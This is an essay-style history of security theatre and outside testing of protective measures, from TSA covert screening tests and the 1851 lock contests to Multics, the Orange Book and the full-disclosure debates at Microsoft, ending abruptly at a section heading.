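# Security theatre and tested security in software, and what the difference means for AI safety

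## What security theatre is, and what it takes to test a protective measure

A protective measure is anything people do or install to protect something, from a lock to a policy. It is security theatre if it makes people feel safer while doing little or nothing to make them safe. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and writer on security, coined the term in his book *Beyond Fear* (2003). He told Rahmanan, for *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (2026), that he invented it to describe the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress set up in November 2001 to screen airline passengers after the attacks of September 11. The idea also applies to software, where a customer can see a padlock icon or a certificate but not whether either one keeps an intruder out. It applies, too, to the safety claims that AI companies publish about their models, which most readers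 cannot check.

Popik's history of the phrase, *Security Theater*, reprints Schneier's original passage. Schneier wrote that a measure should give people a feeling of security in addition to the reality, but that "some countermeasures provide the feeling of security instead of the reality" and are "palliative at best". *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defines theatre by its purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) returns to defining it by its effect, as measures that do nothing to improve anyone's actual security. Defining theatre by its effect is more useful, because an outsider can often find out what a measure does but can rarely establish what its designer intended.

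### Feeling and reality

Schneier (2008) wrote in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* that people can feel secure when they are not, and be secure without feeling it. That gives four combinations of feeling and reality. The examples in the table are adapted from his essays.

| | Feels safe | Feels unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Is safe** | A shopper with a sealed bottle of painkillers, in a country where poisoned ones are very rare | A new mother whose baby is down the hall for a test, in a hospital where abduction is very rare |
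| **Is not safe** | An office tenant who trusts the lobby guard to check photo IDs, on the day an intruder brings one | A rabbit that has just seen the fox |

Security theatre makes people feel safer without making them safer. That may be a kindness to someone who is already safe, but for someone in danger it removes the fear that might have made them act.

Schneier's partial defence of theatre concerns the top row. In 2007 he visited friends in a maternity ward where every newborn wore a radio ankle tag that set off an alarm if the baby was taken through the door. He counted about 233 infant abductions in the United States over 22 years, against some 4 million births a year, or roughly 1 baby in 375,000. Infant mortality was 1 in 145, about 2,600 times higher. Abductions had become even rarer in recent years, mostly because of hospital education programmes, so the tag had little left to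 prevent. But it was inexpensive, and it let a mother relax while the staff had her child. He saw tamper-resistant packaging, which drug makers introduced in the 1980s after some highly publicised poisonings, the same way. A poisoner can get through the seal with a syringe, but the packaging reduced an exaggerated fear to something closer to the actual risk, which was minimal. He even conceded that posting National Guard troops in airports after September 11, with no bullets in their guns, was probably the right thing to do for a jittery public.

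So theatre can be worth its cost when it is cheap and people are more afraid than the facts warrant. Schneier thought such cases were exceptions. In his account, theatre stops being legitimate when it makes people feel safer than they are, or when politicians and companies offer the feeling of security in place of "the hard work of actually making us secure", which he called the usual case. By 2009 he was less supportive of theatre even in the exceptional cases, and wrote that frightened people need direct appeals to their feelings instead.

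Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, welcomed the defence but still called theatre "a kind of fraud". He also reported an objection from the audience at one of Schneier's talks. If the danger grows after the reassurance has worked, people still feel safe and underestimate the new threat, so they move to the bottom row without noticing. Schneier could defend the hospital's ankle tag only because somebody had counted abductions. Without that count, the hospital could not have known whether it was calming a needless fear or covering up a real danger. Software companies rarely have a comparable count of break-ins.

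### Weak measures, deterrents and fraud

A weak measure is not theatre if its maker describes it honestly. Someone who buys a thin bicycle lock sold as good for five minutes outside a shop will trust it about as much as they should. The same lock would be theatre if it were sold as enough to protect a bicycle overnight.

Deterrence is harder to separate from theatre, because both work by changing what people believe. Theatre changes the beliefs of the people being protected, whereas deterrence changes the attacker's. A sign announcing a burglar alarm may protect a house that has no alarm, for as long as burglars believe it. That protection is real, though fragile, even if the sign never stops a burglar who decides to try the door.

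Some security theatre is also fraud. A seller commits fraud by knowing that a measure is useless and claiming otherwise in order to get paid. But a measure can be theatre even if everyone involved believes it works, and the people who install it may be the most convinced. Economic incentives can keep a useless measure on sale even when every seller is sincere. Showing that a measure fails therefore does not show that anybody lied.

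### The vocabulary, on a login page

Suppose customers of an online shop log in with a four-digit code. There are 10,000 possible codes, and the login page allows unlimited guesses.

The missing limit is a vulnerability, a flaw in a system that lets an attacker make it do what its owner forbids. An exploit is a working program or procedure that uses a vulnerability. Here, it is a small program that sends 100 guesses a second and tries every code in 100 seconds. The shop's programmers then write a patch, a change to software that removes a vulnerability, which locks an account after ten wrong guesses. If customers' codes are random, an attacker now has 10 chances in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000, of getting into a given account before it locks.

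Whether that is good enough depends on the threat model, a description of who might attack, how and why. Odds of 1 in 1,000 may be good enough against a jealous ex-partner who wants one particular account. But the same patch protects poorly against a thief who will take any account, because the thief can try ten codes on each of 1,000 customers and expect to get into one.

Assurance is evidence and argument offered to others that a system is secure or safe. To assure its customers, the shop might publish a report by a specialist who spent a week trying to break in, or it might put a picture of a padlock next to the code box. Customers may find the padlock more comforting, but it has no effect on how many guesses an attacker can make at the code.

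### What a real test needs

Experience only sometimes shows whether a protective measure works. Schneier argued that people notice a gap between how secure they feel and how secure they are when they have enough examples to judge by and emotion does not distort their judgment. People can tell fairly soon from crime figures that a burglar alarm is worthless. But if there were no terrorist attacks before or after a new antiterrorism system was introduced, nobody can tell from the record whether it works. A deliberate test can supply the examples that experience does not, but only if it meets four conditions.

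1. Someone has to state a claim. "Our login page is secure" is too vague to fail, whereas "a stranger has at most 1 chance in 1,000 of entering a given account" can turn out to be false.
2. The tester has to be free to try what an attacker would try. A tester who may only type codes by hand will never discover what a program can do at 100 guesses a second.
3. The result has to be able to come out badly. It cannot if the people under test know what is coming. Defense Daily reported on one such case, which the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, wrote up in March 2009. A message on a TSA network had warned staff about covert testers, down to the detail that they travelled as a couple and that the woman's ID photograph did not match her. A TSA official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general that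 someone had compromised the tests.
4. Somebody outside the organisation has to learn the result. Otherwise the organisation can file a bad one away, and the public goes on feeling as it did before.

### The airport tests of 2015 and 2017

On 1 June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through TSA checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). The article described the testers as red teams, people who test a system by acting as its attackers. One tester set off the metal detector, and the screener who then patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. Government officials confirmed that figure of 67 out of 70 to CNN, whose story WTVR published as *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015).

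Three detections in 70 attempts is a rate of about 4%. The sample is not large, but if the attempts were independent and typical, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 1% to 12%, so a good checkpoint could not have done this badly through bad luck alone.

The tests also meet the four requirements fairly well. There was a claim to test, since the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies* (2015) states that checkpoint screening is meant to "deter, detect, and prevent" threats from getting on board. The TSA had long complained that the testers had too much freedom. Its head in 2013, John Pistole, told Congress that red teams were like "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. That complaint does not fit what the inspector general, John Roth, told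 a Senate subcommittee in September 2015. According to Roth's *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (2015), the testers were auditors without special knowledge or training, they tested the checkpoint as a whole under real-world conditions, and the results were consistent at all eight airports. (ABC had written of "dozens" of airports, but Roth was apparently describing the same tests, and his account is first-hand.) He blamed a combination of technology, procedures and human error.

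The TSA case suggests that the outsider in the fourth requirement need not be the general public, but does have to be someone with power over the people under test. The public learned the figure of 67 in 70 from officials who talked to reporters. The official summary withheld even the number of attempts, and Roth could say in open session only that the results were "disappointing and troubling". He told a House subcommittee that the TSA's own covert tests had produced similar failures (Defense Daily, *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*). The agency had known about the problem and carried on until people above it knew too. Within 24 hours of seeing preliminary results, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson summoned the TSA's leaders and ordered a plan to correct the failures, and on the day of the ABC story he announced the transfer of the agency's acting head. The inspector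 general's access to the Secretary seems to have started the repairs before any headline did.

The 2017 follow-up is much weaker evidence. The public part of the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) fits in one paragraph, which reports that inspectors found vulnerabilities in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and made eight recommendations. The only figure for the failure rate comes from Kerley and Cook's *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (2017). A source familiar with the classified report told them that the checkpoints had failed more than half the time and, when they suggested 80%, answered, "You are in the ballpark." The source also called the result an improvement on 2015. If 80% is right, detection had risen from about 4% to about 20%, but without the number of attempts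 or the items the testers carried, outsiders can't tell how much of that rise is real.

Both rounds measured how often screeners find deliberately hidden items. Guns that travellers forget in their bags are easier to spot, so the results are weak evidence of how often screeners find those. The TSA found 2,212 forgotten guns in 2014. The results also don't show which rules are useful, because the auditors tested the whole checkpoint at once.

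### The reply that screening also deters

Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation at Metropolitan State University of Denver, rejects the word "theatre" for passenger screening. He told Rahmanan that much of the checkpoint's effect is to deter people who never come to it. Hijackings of US carriers fell from 26 in 1972 to 2 in 1973, after the government made screening universal in January 1973, even though the equipment was primitive. Rahmanan notes that screening does not account for the whole fall. Price's broader point is that deterred attacks can't be counted because they leave no trace.

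Schneier accepts the principle. In *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*, Schneier (2015) explained that screeners need only be good enough that nobody would build a plot on getting past them, because a passenger caught with a gun faces the police and probably arrest. He disputes that the checkpoints of 2015 were that good. In *Why are We Spending $7 Billion on TSA?*, Schneier (2015) put the tolerable failure rate at around 20% and called 95% too high. If a plot needs four armed passengers to get through separately, all four succeed about 84% of the time at the 2015 failure rate, about 41% at the rate rumoured in 2017, and less than 0.2% at Schneier's 20%.

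A checkpoint's power to deter depends on how often attackers believe it would stop them, so one with a fierce reputation could deter them while catching nobody. But the 67 failures in 70 tests have been public since June 2015, and there has still been no second September 11. That fits Schneier's explanation, that very few people are trying, somewhat better than it fits deterrence by the checkpoint. The evidence is weak, because the TSA changed its procedures after the tests and the locked cockpit doors remained in place.

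The claim that a measure is theatre can itself be tested and found wrong. When Schneier listed useless airport rules for Rahmanan, he started with taking off one's shoes. DHS dropped that rule on 8 July 2025. Covert tests by the inspector general then found that TSA scanners cannot screen shoes effectively, according to WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026). If so, the old rule did protect against someone copying the man who tried to set off a bomb in his shoes in 2001. It did much less against an attacker who looks for whatever the screeners are not checking, and Schneier's objection was always based on that second threat model.

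Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. DHS restricted the key finding to 13 people, and TSA leaders, who would have to fix the problem, were not among them, CBS News reported in *A security warning, buried*. DHS and the TSA call the inspector general's report misleading. They say they have taken all the recommended steps and cite more than 1,000 red-team tests, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, wrote to the TSA in March 2026 that his office had received no written or oral evidence of those steps.

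## Secrecy, certification and the first outside tests, 1851–1988

Long before there was software, people argued about whether strangers should test protective measures and publish what they find. In 1851, Londoners had this argument about door locks.

### The lock contests of 1851

Two firms made the most famous English locks. Joseph Bramah patented his design in 1785, and his firm displayed a padlock in its Piccadilly shop window with a label offering 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. One mechanic tried for a week in 1817 and failed. Chubb's "detector" lock of 1818 showed its owner when somebody had tried to pick it, and Chubb publicised the case of a convict who worked on one for several weeks in 1824 and failed to open it. Churchill (2015), in *The spectacle of security*, explains that such trials had a commercial purpose, because displaying a lock doesn't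 show whether it can stop somebody from opening it.

Alfred Hobbs came to the Great Exhibition in Hyde Park as the agent of an American lockmaker, Day & Newell, and announced that he could easily pick any lock made in England. On 22 July 1851, before eleven witnesses, he opened a Chubb lock on a strong-room door in Westminster in 25 minutes and locked it again in seven. Chubb's firm was invited but sent nobody. Its defenders objected that this was an ordinary lock, not one made for a challenge. The fullest account is Hobbs and Dodd's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), which is partisan, since Hobbs corrected its proofs, but prints his opponents' letters at length.

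Three arbitrators agreed terms with both sides for the attempt on the Bramah padlock. Hobbs had 30 days alone in an upstairs room with the lock, which sat between boards so that he could reach only the keyhole. The arbitrators sealed up the key, and an iron band covered the keyhole whenever he was away. He began on 24 July and showed them the open lock on 23 August, after 51 hours of work over 16 days.

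Lockmakers had judged security by counting combinations. The Bramah padlock had 18 sliders, and the key had to push each one to the right depth. If each slider had ten possible depths (a round number for illustration), there would be 10<sup>18</sup> arrangements to try. But Hobbs kept a turning pressure on the barrel, which made some sliders bind harder than others. He eased a binding slider along until he felt its notch line up. Working one slider at a time, he would have needed at most 10 × 18 = 180 trials, plus the work of finding which slider was binding. Bramah's firm had cut false notches to mislead anyone who tried this. They slowed Hobbs, but they felt different from the true ones.

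The firm paid under protest, pointing out that nobody had watched Hobbs work and that he had screwed part of his apparatus to the boards, which a burglar could hardly do to an iron door unnoticed. The padlock was also forty years old, with iron sliders where the firm now used steel. The Exhibition's own jury doubted that picking a lock under such conditions proved it insecure. These are reasonable objections to treating the trial as evidence about burglars, but they do less to defend the claim on the label, which the firm had written about a lock it had chosen. The firm also admitted that it could not open the lock even after Hobbs had explained how, so its own failures to pick it had always been weak evidence of security. Hobbs put a Day & Newell lock through a similar trial, and a locksmith called Garbutt returned it unopened after 30 days.

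### Whether publication helps thieves

*The Times* worried that the contests would spread a taste for lock-picking, and some journalists refused to describe the method. Hobbs and Dodd replied that "rogues knew a good deal about lock-picking long before locksmiths discussed it". They argued that dishonest people will be the first to exploit a weak lock, so secrecy mainly deprives honest owners of a warning. They compared this with recent reports on how dairies adulterated London's milk. The milkmen already knew the methods, so the reports only taught customers to be careful.

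The record fits neither side very well. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had described Hobbs's method nearly twenty years earlier, so it was hardly a secret. But thieves do not seem to have used it, either before or after he demonstrated it. Churchill reports that George Price, a safe-maker who made many enquiries in the 1850s, could not find one case of a thief picking a good modern lock. Price later examined 36 safe-breakings and found that only two involved picking. The thieves who stole bullion from the South-Eastern Railway in 1855 copied the keys. The Cornhill burglars of 1865 left the lock alone, hammered wedges into the frame of the safe and wrenched the door open. The trials had been stringent, but their threat model was a patient man with fine tools and did not include forcing a safe open. Churchill argues that the contests had kept makers busy with locks while they neglected safes.

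### Kerckhoffs's principle

If a maker publishes a design, something else has to keep the thief out. For ciphers, Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, argued that this should be the key. Kerckhoffs (1883), in *La cryptographie militaire*, set six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system, meaning its tables, code dictionaries and machines, must not require secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without harm. The key, a short piece of information such as a word, stays secret, and the correspondents must be able to change it at will. In the modern wording of Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys, and its designer should treat everything else as public knowledge. The principle doesn't require the designer to publish the design.

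Kerckhoffs had a practical reason for his principle. The French army used a code dictionary, and because many people held copies, it might lose one in any engagement. An army can change a key in a moment but cannot quickly replace all its dictionaries. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people who quote the principle often forget its requirement that the key be replaceable.

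The principle also makes outside testing possible. A tester who receives everything except the key knows what the enemy will eventually know, so her failure to break the cipher is evidence that it is secure. If security depends on a hidden method, a tester may fail only because she lacks the manual, and giving it to her weakens the protection she is supposed to test. Kerckhoffs wanted a cipher that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He added that officers would keep making blunders until they learned to break ciphers themselves.

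A large number of possible keys did not guarantee security either. A cipher that consistently replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> possible keys. Kerckhoffs said that such systems offered no security, because the most common symbol probably stands for E and the other letters can be worked out from there. The lockmakers had likewise mistaken a large number of combinations for security.

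Secrecy is still useful as one layer among several. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" And What They Mean for Transparent AI*, accept that designers who already use the best measures available can make attackers' work harder by also keeping the details secret. They object to secrecy as the main protection, because it gives a false sense of security and shuts out useful criticism. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* summarises legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that secrecy helps little when attackers can probe a system with little expense or risk, and more when probing is expensive, dangerous or impossible. An army gains by hiding a minefield because the enemy risks soldiers' lives each time it probes for mines. Anyone who buys a copy of a program can attack it at home a million times for almost nothing.

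### Tiger teams and the Multics test

In the early 1970s the US military had no computer that it trusted to keep secret files from users without the right clearance, so it ran separate machines instead. One panel estimated that this cost the Air Force alone perhaps $100 million extra a year. "Tiger teams", an early form of red teaming, were groups of experts who tried to break into a system with permission. They had already defeated several operating systems, including IBM's OS/360, but the managers of those systems rarely released the details.

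The test of Multics is an exception. MIT and its partners began designing this time-sharing system in 1965, with security as a main goal, and Honeywell sold it. When the Air Force offered to pay for better security, Honeywell declined, saying Multics was already secure enough. Paul Karger and Roger Schell, two Air Force officers who had worked on Multics as students, set out to find evidence that it was not. They described their attack in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974) and looked back on it in *Thirty Years Later* (2002).

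The project ran from March 1972 to June 1973 and took less than half of one person's time. It aimed to find only one vulnerability each in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. The testers rehearsed each attack on an Air Force machine and then carried it out on MIT's.

- In the hardware, a test program that ran for 1,100 hours found no failing components. It did turn up a sequence of instructions that let a user read or change data without permission. Honeywell's engineers had apparently introduced the error in a modification at MIT and then copied it to every other site.
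- In the software they found three vulnerabilities without searching systematically. One was in the routine that checked requests from ordinary programs to the privileged core of the system, and it let a user trick the core into breaking the rules on the user's behalf.
- To test the procedures, they planted a trap door, a hidden way in, on MIT's development machine for the next model of Multics. Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. They had made it harmless, and their report even contained a hint about it, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when an audit at General Motors came across an odd error message. (A history on the website Multicians says that nobody ever found a back door in that model. The men who planted it are the better witnesses.)

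The Air Force held back the report until programmers had repaired the holes it described. Meanwhile, in September 1973, a Phoenix newspaper carried a press release in which Honeywell said that the Air Force had found some problems and that all of them were fixed. Honeywell also falsely claimed that the Air Force now "certified" the security of Multics.

Closing every known hole would not have proved the claim. Karger and Schell wrote that a tiger team can show that vulnerabilities exist but "cannot prove their non-existence". Two people working part-time had found the holes they wanted in every area they tried, which suggests that many more remained. In February 1974 Jerome Saltzer of MIT sent 19 colleagues *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (Saltzer, 1974), which listed known holes that MIT had still not fixed. Repairs could also introduce new errors, as Honeywell's hardware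 modification had. Ordinary testing has almost no chance of finding a trap door that opens only to a password, because eight random letters give about 209 billion possibilities and the tester doesn't know which part of the system to try them on.

Karger and Schell wanted to rebuild Multics around a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt to access data. It has to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to prove correct. The Air Force began the work but ordered it stopped in August 1976.

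### The Orange Book

The idea survived in the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a grading scheme that the Department of Defense published in 1983 and revised in 1985. It was known as the Orange Book, after its cover, and had seven classes, each adding requirements to the one below.

| Class | What a system needed |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing; it had failed to reach a higher class |
| C1 | Users log in and can restrict access to their own files |
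| C2 | A record of what each individual user does |
| B1 | Labels such as "Secret" on data, with rules that users cannot override |
| B2 | A formal model of the rules, a well-structured design and a search for hidden channels that leak data |
| B3 | A reference monitor small enough to analyse and test thoroughly |
| A1 | The features of B3, plus a formal specification of the design and mathematical arguments that it obeys the rules |

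Evaluators from the government's National Computer Security Center read the design documents and checked that the security features worked as described. For class B1 and above, they also searched the source code for flaws. Class A1 required makers to keep strict control of the compiler they used to build new versions. A compiler is the program that translates source code into runnable code. The rule came from the Multics report, which had warned that a doctored compiler could insert a trap door into everything it translated, including later versions of itself. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, later built such a compiler and described it in 1984.

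This was much more demanding than a press release, but it was slow. Multics received its B2 rating in September 1985, nearly twelve years after the Air Force published the design for its security enhancements. Much of that time passed before the criteria existed, but according to Multicians, the developers still had to change the system and write documentation for the evaluators. Evaluations often took years, and makers had to pay for the extra engineering and paperwork. Each rating covered only one version of a product, which its maker might replace before the certificate arrived. Honeywell stopped developing Multics the same year the system received its rating. Only the government and its contractors could read the final report, so the public could not see the reasons for the rating.

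Most customers kept buying products that nobody had evaluated. Makers said that buyers would not pay for high assurance, and buyers said that no mainstream maker had ever offered it to them. Both may have been right. Karger and Schell add a technical reason. Honeywell shipped the security enhancements to every Multics customer, so application developers had to make their programs work with the enhancements switched on. Other makers mostly aimed for the weaker class B1 and sold security as an optional extra. Many application developers did not know about the option, so a customer who bought it could find that other software no longer worked properly. Karger and Schell had both helped to design class A1 systems and were not neutral about the merits of A1. But those systems, one of them for Digital's popular VAX computers, show that the technology was feasible.

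### The Morris worm and CERT

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the early internet. It guessed passwords and exploited a debugging feature that many sites had left on in their mail software. It also used a buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends more text than a program has room for and the excess overwrites instructions about what to do next. Multics had largely avoided buffer overflows because of its programming language and hardware. The worm destroyed no files, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until they were too slow to use. The usual estimate of 6,000 infected machines, about a tenth of the internet, was little better than a guess.

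Administrators had struggled to find out what was happening and whom to call. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the CERT Coordination Center, which handled emergencies and also became a clearing house for vulnerabilities. As *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) describes, anyone who found a flaw reported it to CERT, which verified it, told the maker privately, and published the details once a patch was ready. This kept flaws secret from attackers who had not already found them. But CERT would not publish without a patch and at first set no deadline for one, so a maker could leave a flaw unfixed without consequence while its customers remained unaware of it.

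According to Schneier, many flaws went unfixed for years as a result, and some makers threatened researchers who wanted to go public. He was arguing for full disclosure and gave no count, so the number of unfixed flaws is uncertain. CERT eventually gave makers a 45-day deadline, but by then frustrated researchers had begun publishing flaws themselves.

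## Public disclosure and the change at Microsoft, 1993–2004

From 1993 those researchers could publish regularly on Bugtraq, an email list where anyone could discuss security flaws in full detail. Until then, most such details had stayed on closed mailing lists for experts or in academic papers. Rauch wrote in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* that the list was founded on the idea that nobody can improve security without understanding the problems that exist. He was not neutral, since he was writing in 1999 as a founder of the company that by then ran the list. Publishing the details of a vulnerability to everyone, whether or not a patch exists, became known as full disclosure.

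A posting might be a few lines from an administrator who suspected that an intruder had come in through a particular program, or several pages analysing a flaw. Many postings included an exploit. According to Rauch, even more included a workaround or a home-made patch that readers could use until the maker released an official one.

Elias Levy, who called himself Aleph One, moderated Bugtraq. In *Administrivia* (Aleph One, 1999), he advised anyone who found a flaw to give the maker a week or two to reply and then a reasonable time to write a patch, and to post the flaw if the maker stayed silent or kept missing deadlines. This is close to what people now call coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker first and publishing after a patch or an agreed deadline. But Levy did not insist on it, and he would rather see someone post a flaw without warning than keep it secret.

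### Why publish a working exploit

Software makers often dismissed reported flaws as "theoretical", and supporters of full disclosure thought that only a working exploit could refute them. Schneier explained that if a researcher published a vague warning, the maker could deny that the flaw was real. If the researcher added technical details, the maker could still call the attack theoretical. But if the researcher published a working exploit, customers could run it themselves, then run it again later to test the patch. Schneier accused Microsoft of playing down flaws until somebody produced exploit code.

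His example of the alternative was a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video. Niels Ferguson, a security researcher, found the flaw in 2001 but withheld the details because he feared prosecution under a US copyright law. Intel called the attack theoretical and maintained that the system was secure. A company thinking of buying the system had to take either Ferguson's word or Intel's.

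Supporters also shared Hobbs and Dodd's view that secrecy mainly deprives honest people of a warning. Rauch wrote that attackers often had exploits months or even years before the maker heard of the problem. He also thought that publicity taught programmers to avoid old mistakes, and claimed that new buffer-overflow exploits had slowed from about ten a week to a trickle. That claim was premature, since two of the worst worms of the next four years, Code Red and Slammer, used buffer overflows in Microsoft's software.

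### The L0pht

The L0pht (pronounced "loft") was a group of hackers with a shared workshop near Boston. Its tagline, which Goerzen and Coleman quote in *Hacking Security*, was "make the theoretical practical". Its best-known program, L0phtCrack, recovered passwords from Microsoft's Windows NT in days, and sometimes only hours, though experts had said this would take thousands of years.

L0phtCrack could work out a Windows NT password one part at a time, much as Hobbs had opened the Bramah padlock. To stay compatible with older systems, Windows NT converted each password to capital letters, split it into two halves of seven characters, and stored a scrambled copy of each half. An attacker could then guess the halves separately. A 14-character password of capital letters and digits has about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> possibilities, but its two halves have only about 160 billion in total. Administrators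 used L0phtCrack to find weak passwords on their own networks, and intruders used it to break into other people's.

In 1998 another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released Back Orifice, which let its user control a Windows machine remotely, with or without the owner's consent. Goerzen and Coleman write that Microsoft and other makers responded to such tools by denying responsibility and vilifying the hackers.

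On 19 May 1998 seven members of the L0pht testified to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. They had agreed to come only if they could use their hacker names. According to the transcript, *Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998), Mudge said that many companies had fixed flaws only after the L0pht went public, because ignoring a problem was cheaper and they faced no liability. Weld Pond, who had worked on L0phtCrack, said that some companies wrote a fix but gave it only to customers who complained. He contrasted them with Kryptonite, which sold bicycle locks for $30 to $40 and promised customers up to $1,000 if their bicycles were stolen. Space Rogue said that someone buying a car with bulletproof glass can see how thick it is, whereas someone buying Windows had to rely on Microsoft saying "Trust us".

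Newspapers paid more attention to the L0pht's claim that it could make the internet unusable across the country within 30 minutes. Mudge said that a single member could do it by cutting the big networks off from one another. Nobody ever tested the claim, and accounts differ on whether the flaw had already been fixed. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs (1998) wrote in its summary that nobody had done anything to remedy the problem. Space Rogue said in Decipher's *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2025) that the flaw was in the protocol networks use to tell each other where to send traffic, and that vendors had already patched it. Both accounts may be right, since Mudge told the senators that he knew of dozens of such methods.

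The senators were delighted with their witnesses, and Joseph Lieberman compared them to Rachel Carson, who had warned the public about pesticides. According to Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats*, hackers became respectable in the 1990s by negotiating with makers over how to publish flaws and by working on their public image, partly by adopting the labels "white hat", "grey hat" and "black hat" to show who was willing to break the law. In 2000 the L0pht merged with a new security company, @stake. Microsoft, too, began hiring from the community it had attacked. Some hackers saw this as selling out, and a faction that opposed publishing flaws at all broke into the systems of those who had turned professional.

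### Culp's case against "information anarchy"

Scott Culp managed the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handled reports of flaws. Culp (2001) wrote *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* after a year in which five worms (Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda) had done, by his estimate, billions of dollars of damage. He accepted that none of them could have existed without flaws in Windows, Linux and Solaris, but argued that complex software will always have flaws, so what people do with knowledge of them matters all the more. Before each worm appeared, someone had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting the flaws it used. The worms used the same techniques, and some even reused the code and file names.

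Culp then took the supposed benefits of full disclosure in turn.

- **Helping administrators.** An administrator needs the patch or a workaround and does not need to know how the attack works, just as nobody has to know how to cause a headache in order to take an aspirin.
- **Spurring customers to act.** Makers had released patches long before the worms, in some cases a year before, and few customers had installed them.
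- **Putting pressure on makers.** If discussing flaws openly always leads to attacks, makers will have to find other ways to protect their customers.

He thought researchers should still discuss flaws publicly, but only after telling the maker and waiting for the patch. They should then publish which products the flaw affects, what an attacker could do and how to stop it. He expected worms to keep appearing, but thought novices would find them harder to write.

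eEye Digital Security found the flaw in Microsoft's web server that the Code Red worm later exploited, and reported it privately. Microsoft published a warning and a patch in June 2001. Code Red struck less than a month later and infected nearly half a million servers, according to Lemos in *Slammed And Blasted A Decade Ago, Microsoft Got Serious About Security*. eEye's co-founder, Marc Maiffret, said that the company never released an advisory before the maker had a chance to produce a patch, although it refused to hold back technical details afterwards. The disclosure that preceded the worm was therefore much closer to coordinated disclosure than to anarchy. But the case does support Culp's view that details can be dangerous even when a patch exists, because customers are slow to install it.

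In November 2001 Microsoft announced a coalition with five security companies, whose members would withhold exploit code and details of how to attack a flaw for 30 days after the first warning, as Poulsen (2001) reported in *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan*. The plan's chief architect was Chris Wysopal of @stake, previously known as Weld Pond. Under this rule, the details of the Code Red flaw would still have been unpublished when the worm struck, though the worm's author might have found the flaw anyway by comparing the patched program with the old one.

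The rule would not have helped against the Slammer worm. David Litchfield, a British researcher, found the flaw it used in SQL Server, Microsoft's database program. The Register (2002) reported the patch in July 2002, and an exploit demonstrated at a hacker conference that summer drew more attention to the flaw. In January 2003, Slammer reached 90% of vulnerable servers within ten minutes. Litchfield estimated that fewer than one server in ten had the patch. Culp was right that publicity often failed to make customers act.

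### The replies

Culp had compared full disclosure to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Schneier replied that there really was a fire, since a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it. He also pointed out that Culp had asked researchers for silence without promising prompt repairs in return. Software makers had been slow to repair flaws when researchers reported them privately through CERT. Schneier argued, without giving figures, that since full disclosure had become normal, companies that used to belittle flaws had begun patching them as quickly as possible.

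Levy, who had stepped down as Bugtraq's moderator, called the coalition an "information cartel". Its members could share details of vulnerabilities with one another, and with clients who signed a confidentiality agreement, while everybody else waited. He doubted that members would apply the ban among themselves. Maiffret thought Microsoft wanted to spare itself embarrassment. Both men worked for companies that benefited from open publication, and the coalition's members stood to gain from restricting it. Wysopal said he wanted the rules to be as strict for software makers as for researchers.

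The two sides agreed on more than their insults suggest. Schneier agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible, and he wanted researchers to give makers a few weeks' notice. But he did not think makers should have unlimited time or that researchers should withhold demonstration code. By July 2002, Morgenstern and Parker (2002) were arguing in *The Realities of Disclosure* for a compromise in which the researcher tells the maker first and publishes if the maker ignores the warning.

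Schneier framed the remaining disagreement in terms of a flaw's "window of exposure", the area under a curve of the danger it poses over time. The danger climbs as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when somebody writes a tool that needs no skill to use, and falls after a patch comes out, though never to zero. Secrecy keeps the danger low but may prolong it for years, whereas publication increases it but may shorten it.

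Publishing a flaw can raise or lower customers' total exposure to attack, as some invented numbers show. If 20 attackers know of a secret flaw that the maker does not fix for two years, the exposure is 480 attacker-months. If publication raises the number of attackers to 1,000 but every customer installs a patch within ten days, the total is about 330. If customers take three months, it is 3,000. Neither Schneier nor Culp had measured total exposure. Schneier's case rested on how quickly makers write patches once a flaw is public, and Culp's on how slowly customers install them.

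### The memo and the halt in development

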